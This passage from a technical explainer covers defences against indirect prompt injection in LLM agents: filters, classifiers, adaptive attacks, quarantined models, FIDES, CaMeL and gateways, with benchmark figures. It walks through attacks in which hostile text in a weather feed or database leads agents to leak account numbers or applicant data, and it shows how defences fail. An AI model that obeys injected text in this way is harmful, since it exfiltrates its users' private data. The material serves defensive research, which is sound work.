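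The researchers also tested a filter that removes private information from outgoing tool calls when the user's request doesn't require it. In the Sacramento theft, it might have removed the account numbers from the email, because the user had asked only about flood warnings. On its own, this filter reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to 18.2%. Combined with rewriting, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 58.4% of its tasks, compared with 74.1% with rewriting alone.

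### When the attacker adapts

Defences that look strong against fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

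AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past marking as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded more than 95% of the time. Of the four classifiers they tested, three let through more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%. They used different tests for different defences, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences.

The rewriting filter wasn't among the twelve, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran their own harder test of it on AgentDojo's team-chat tasks. The attack success rate rose from zero in the first table to 30%, still well below the 75.5% for a rival filter in the same test.

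These attackers had large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, detailed knowledge of the defence, which someone tampering with a weather feed may lack. However, anyone can download the popular classifiers and practise against them in private. A classifier may still stop much of the crude hostile text common on the web, and Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful but limited for this reason. It makes sense to run one, but having one is a poor reason to give an agent access to email.

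Marking, classifiers and rewriting all depend on a model judging the attacker's words correctly. None of the twelve defences takes the alternative approach, which is to let a model read those words and be fooled, but give it no way to do anything harmful.

### A model that can read but not act

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this the dual LLM pattern. It works as follows:

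1. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the tools. It never reads the outside text.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside text and answers a question about it. It has no tools.
3. The host stores the answer under a name, such as `summary`. The planning model can use that name in a later tool call without seeing what it stands for.

A malicious flood warning can still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only write an answer, not open a document or send a message.

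*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* tests a lighter version, in which the extracted data does go back to the agent's main model. Before each tool call, the main model writes a description of the data the tool should return, including its format and limits. Another model call then extracts only the data that fits this description.

Extraction alone doesn't work for a forecaster's discussion, because the data the agent needs is a long piece of prose. The researchers therefore added a check for long text, in which the host shows the text to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the host either rejects the text or has the model remove the passages that prompted the call.

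On AgentDojo, extraction and this check together brought the average attack success rate below 1% across three open-weight models, with moderate losses of useful work. They allowed between 0.2 and 1 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks, compared with 3 to 6 for the best of the other defences in the study. However, all the attacks were fixed in advance, and the check on long text would miss hostile text that has no effect until, for example, the user asks to send an email. That text wouldn't prompt a tool call during the check, so the host would let it through.

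Keeping the answer away from the planning model closes that gap but leaves another. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the quarantined model reads private notes as well as hostile text. The hostile text makes the model quote the notes in its answer, and the plan then sends the answer out. The attack works without adding a tool call or changing the plan. To prevent it, the host has to track where the answer came from and who may read it.

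### Turning tools off after the text arrives

The simplest way for the host to use labels is to disable every consequential tool for the rest of the session once the model has read outside text. Hostile text then cannot make the model send an email, for example, because the mail tool is disabled. The host needs only the label rules described earlier and a list of consequential tools.

Costa and colleagues measured how the rules affect task completion, again on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Averaged over the benchmark's four sets, the share of tasks completed fell from 84% for an ordinary agent without rules to 42% with them. The drop was largest in the team-chat tasks, from 93% to 20%. Completion did not fall on travel tasks, because the rules let the agent use many of the travel tools after reading untrusted text.

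Their own design, FIDES, avoids much of this loss by keeping untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns a record, the host passes the trusted fields to the planning model and replaces each untrusted field with a name. If the planning model needs information about a hidden field, it can query a quarantined model, and it can require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and read only that. Before every consequential call, the host checks the labels of the call and its inputs.

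| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES with its rules switched off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with label rules | 50% | 0 |

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted a few more successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed them and judged that they hadn't really succeeded. With the rules switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, which shows that hiding text isn't enough if the model can view it on request and then act freely.

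The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, and a real operator has to find those places without such a list. The two zeros do have one advantage over the zero for rewriting, which is that the host enforces the rules in ordinary code, so a better-worded attack can't get around them if the labels are right.

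The loss of useful work also depends on the model. FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules when both used GPT-4o. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, the lead was 16 points.

### Fixing the whole plan in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further than FIDES by fixing the whole plan before any tool runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) states the general principle as planning in a trusted state and not changing the plan afterwards. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

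According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes a successor to CaMeL, the interpreter attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Before each tool call runs, a policy allows or denies it based on the call, its inputs and their tags.

CaMeL is slow and uses many tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an agent with no defence. On two of AgentDojo's four sets, it took 8,417 seconds to get through one series of attacks, compared with 3,348 for their filters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to check in advance where a program will send information.

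Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, provide figures for newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one agent that delegates work to the others, and ran 949 attacks on each model. They left CaMeL's policies empty, so the results reflect the fixed plans alone:

| Model | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, CaMeL in each agent |
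| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models no longer need such a design, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and stronger ones might succeed.

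On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 the average loss was 13.4 points, so the loss seems to shrink as models get better at writing plans. Most failures occurred because a task turned out, halfway through, to need a step that the plan didn't include. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's result in advance, so the researchers had to add it to the tool descriptions.

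### The weather request under a fixed plan

Suppose the Sacramento user asks the agent to email her sister a summary of the warnings in force, and types her sister's address. The planning model reads this request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan like this:

```
alerts  = get_alerts("CA")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the warnings for Sacramento", alerts)
send_mail(to=sister_address, body=summary)
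```

The planning model has now finished. The host runs the first line and stores the server's reply as `alerts`, with the label untrusted. In the second line, the quarantined model reads the alerts and writes a summary, which is also untrusted. In the third line, the mail tool checks its inputs. It accepts untrusted text in the body because the alerts are public, but it requires a trusted recipient. The address came from the user, so the tool sends the email.

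If an attacker adds a request for the user's account numbers to a flood warning, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may well be fooled, but the plan has no step that opens a document, and nothing in the warning can add one.

Suppose she asks the agent to write to the office that issued the warning, at the address in the alert's `contact` field. The mail tool would reject the address because it came from the feed. It would reject a genuine address as well as an attacker's, since both have the same label. Instead of rejecting the address outright, the host could ask her to confirm it. This would be more useful than most approval prompts because it would show her the one value that someone else had chosen.

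This design also solves the earlier problem of a strict host refusing to send the email about dinner after the agent had read the alerts. With a fixed plan, the alerts never enter the planning model's context, so the host still trusts a later request to email her sister. To preserve that trust when it answers her questions, the host has to show her the summary on screen without adding it to the planning model's context.

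### What still gets through

The attacker can no longer choose what the agent does, but can still affect what it reports. A hostile warning could make the quarantined model write that a flooded road is open, and the sister would receive that from an address she trusts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* makes the same point about an agent that emails a day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan guarantees that the email goes to the right person, but a hostile calendar entry can still change its contents. If the sister has an agent that reads her email, the hostile text could also change what that agent does.

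A false value needs no injection at all. The fruit grower's plan would be even shorter:

```
low = get_forecast(orchard).low
if low < 0:
    heaters_on()
```

The plan has two outcomes, and the forecast determines which one happens. If someone changes the forecast low from −2 °C to 4 °C, the host follows the plan exactly and the heaters stay off. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a failure of the design, because the grower's own request created both outcomes. The grower still needs the comparison with other feeds.

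Accidental errors can get through the same way. In several trajectories, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw an agent fail to find data for the requested equipment or period and return data for a similar one instead. The substitution went undetected, and the plan continued. A weather server that returned the forecast for the next town would cause the same kind of error. An ordinary agent might catch it, because it reads the reply before its next step.

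Branches also create a problem for labels. Suppose the plan emails the user's boss if there is a warning and her sister if there isn't. Both addresses are trusted, but which one the mail tool receives depends on the alert. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that branches can also leak private data. In its example, hostile text makes the quarantined model's answer depend on the user's private notes, so the choice of branch reveals information about them. Each branch leaks only one bit, but a plan that repeats the choice many times could reveal more.

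### In the host, in a gateway or in separate sessions

Only the host can run the full design, because only the host controls what each model reads. A company that uses a commercial host and can't change the host's code can instead place a gateway between the host and the tool servers, so that every call and result passes through one program under the company's control.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe several gateway products. MCP-Gateway, from the security company Lasso, intercepts the traffic and applies one set of access rules to all servers. MCP Guardian adds approval steps. A gateway can also run a classifier on each result. If all the servers are behind the gateway, it can turn off the mail tool after a weather reply has passed through.

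A gateway normally receives tool calls and results but not the user's request, so it can't determine whether the user typed a recipient's address or the model copied it from a flood warning. It could search earlier results for the same address, which would catch a direct copy but not an address the model had put together from pieces. A rewriting filter in a gateway would have the same problem, because the filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested relies on the user's request. A gateway also can't control what the host does itself, such as loading an image from a URL in the model's answer.

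An ordinary sandbox limits the connections a program can make but doesn't check the text sent over them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if the sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

The host can use separate sessions without new software. If the weather tools have their own session, an attacker who sends a hostile alert has nothing to steal there and no tool to misuse. This protection holds however well the attacker words the alert, but it ends as soon as text passes from that session to another.

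Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each of which ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants in a database to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that queried the database and the agent in charge both followed their plans correctly, but the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sent the messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a plan with an extra email to the outsider.

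The researchers fixed this by splitting each request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. This change stopped the few attacks on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that had got past CaMeL, but it reduced the share of completed maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

People can make the same mistake as the agent in charge. If the Sacramento user copies a summary of the warnings from her weather session and pastes it into the session with her mail, the attacker's lines arrive as part of her message, which the agent trusts more than any tool result. She would be safer typing in her own words that there is a flood warning until six.
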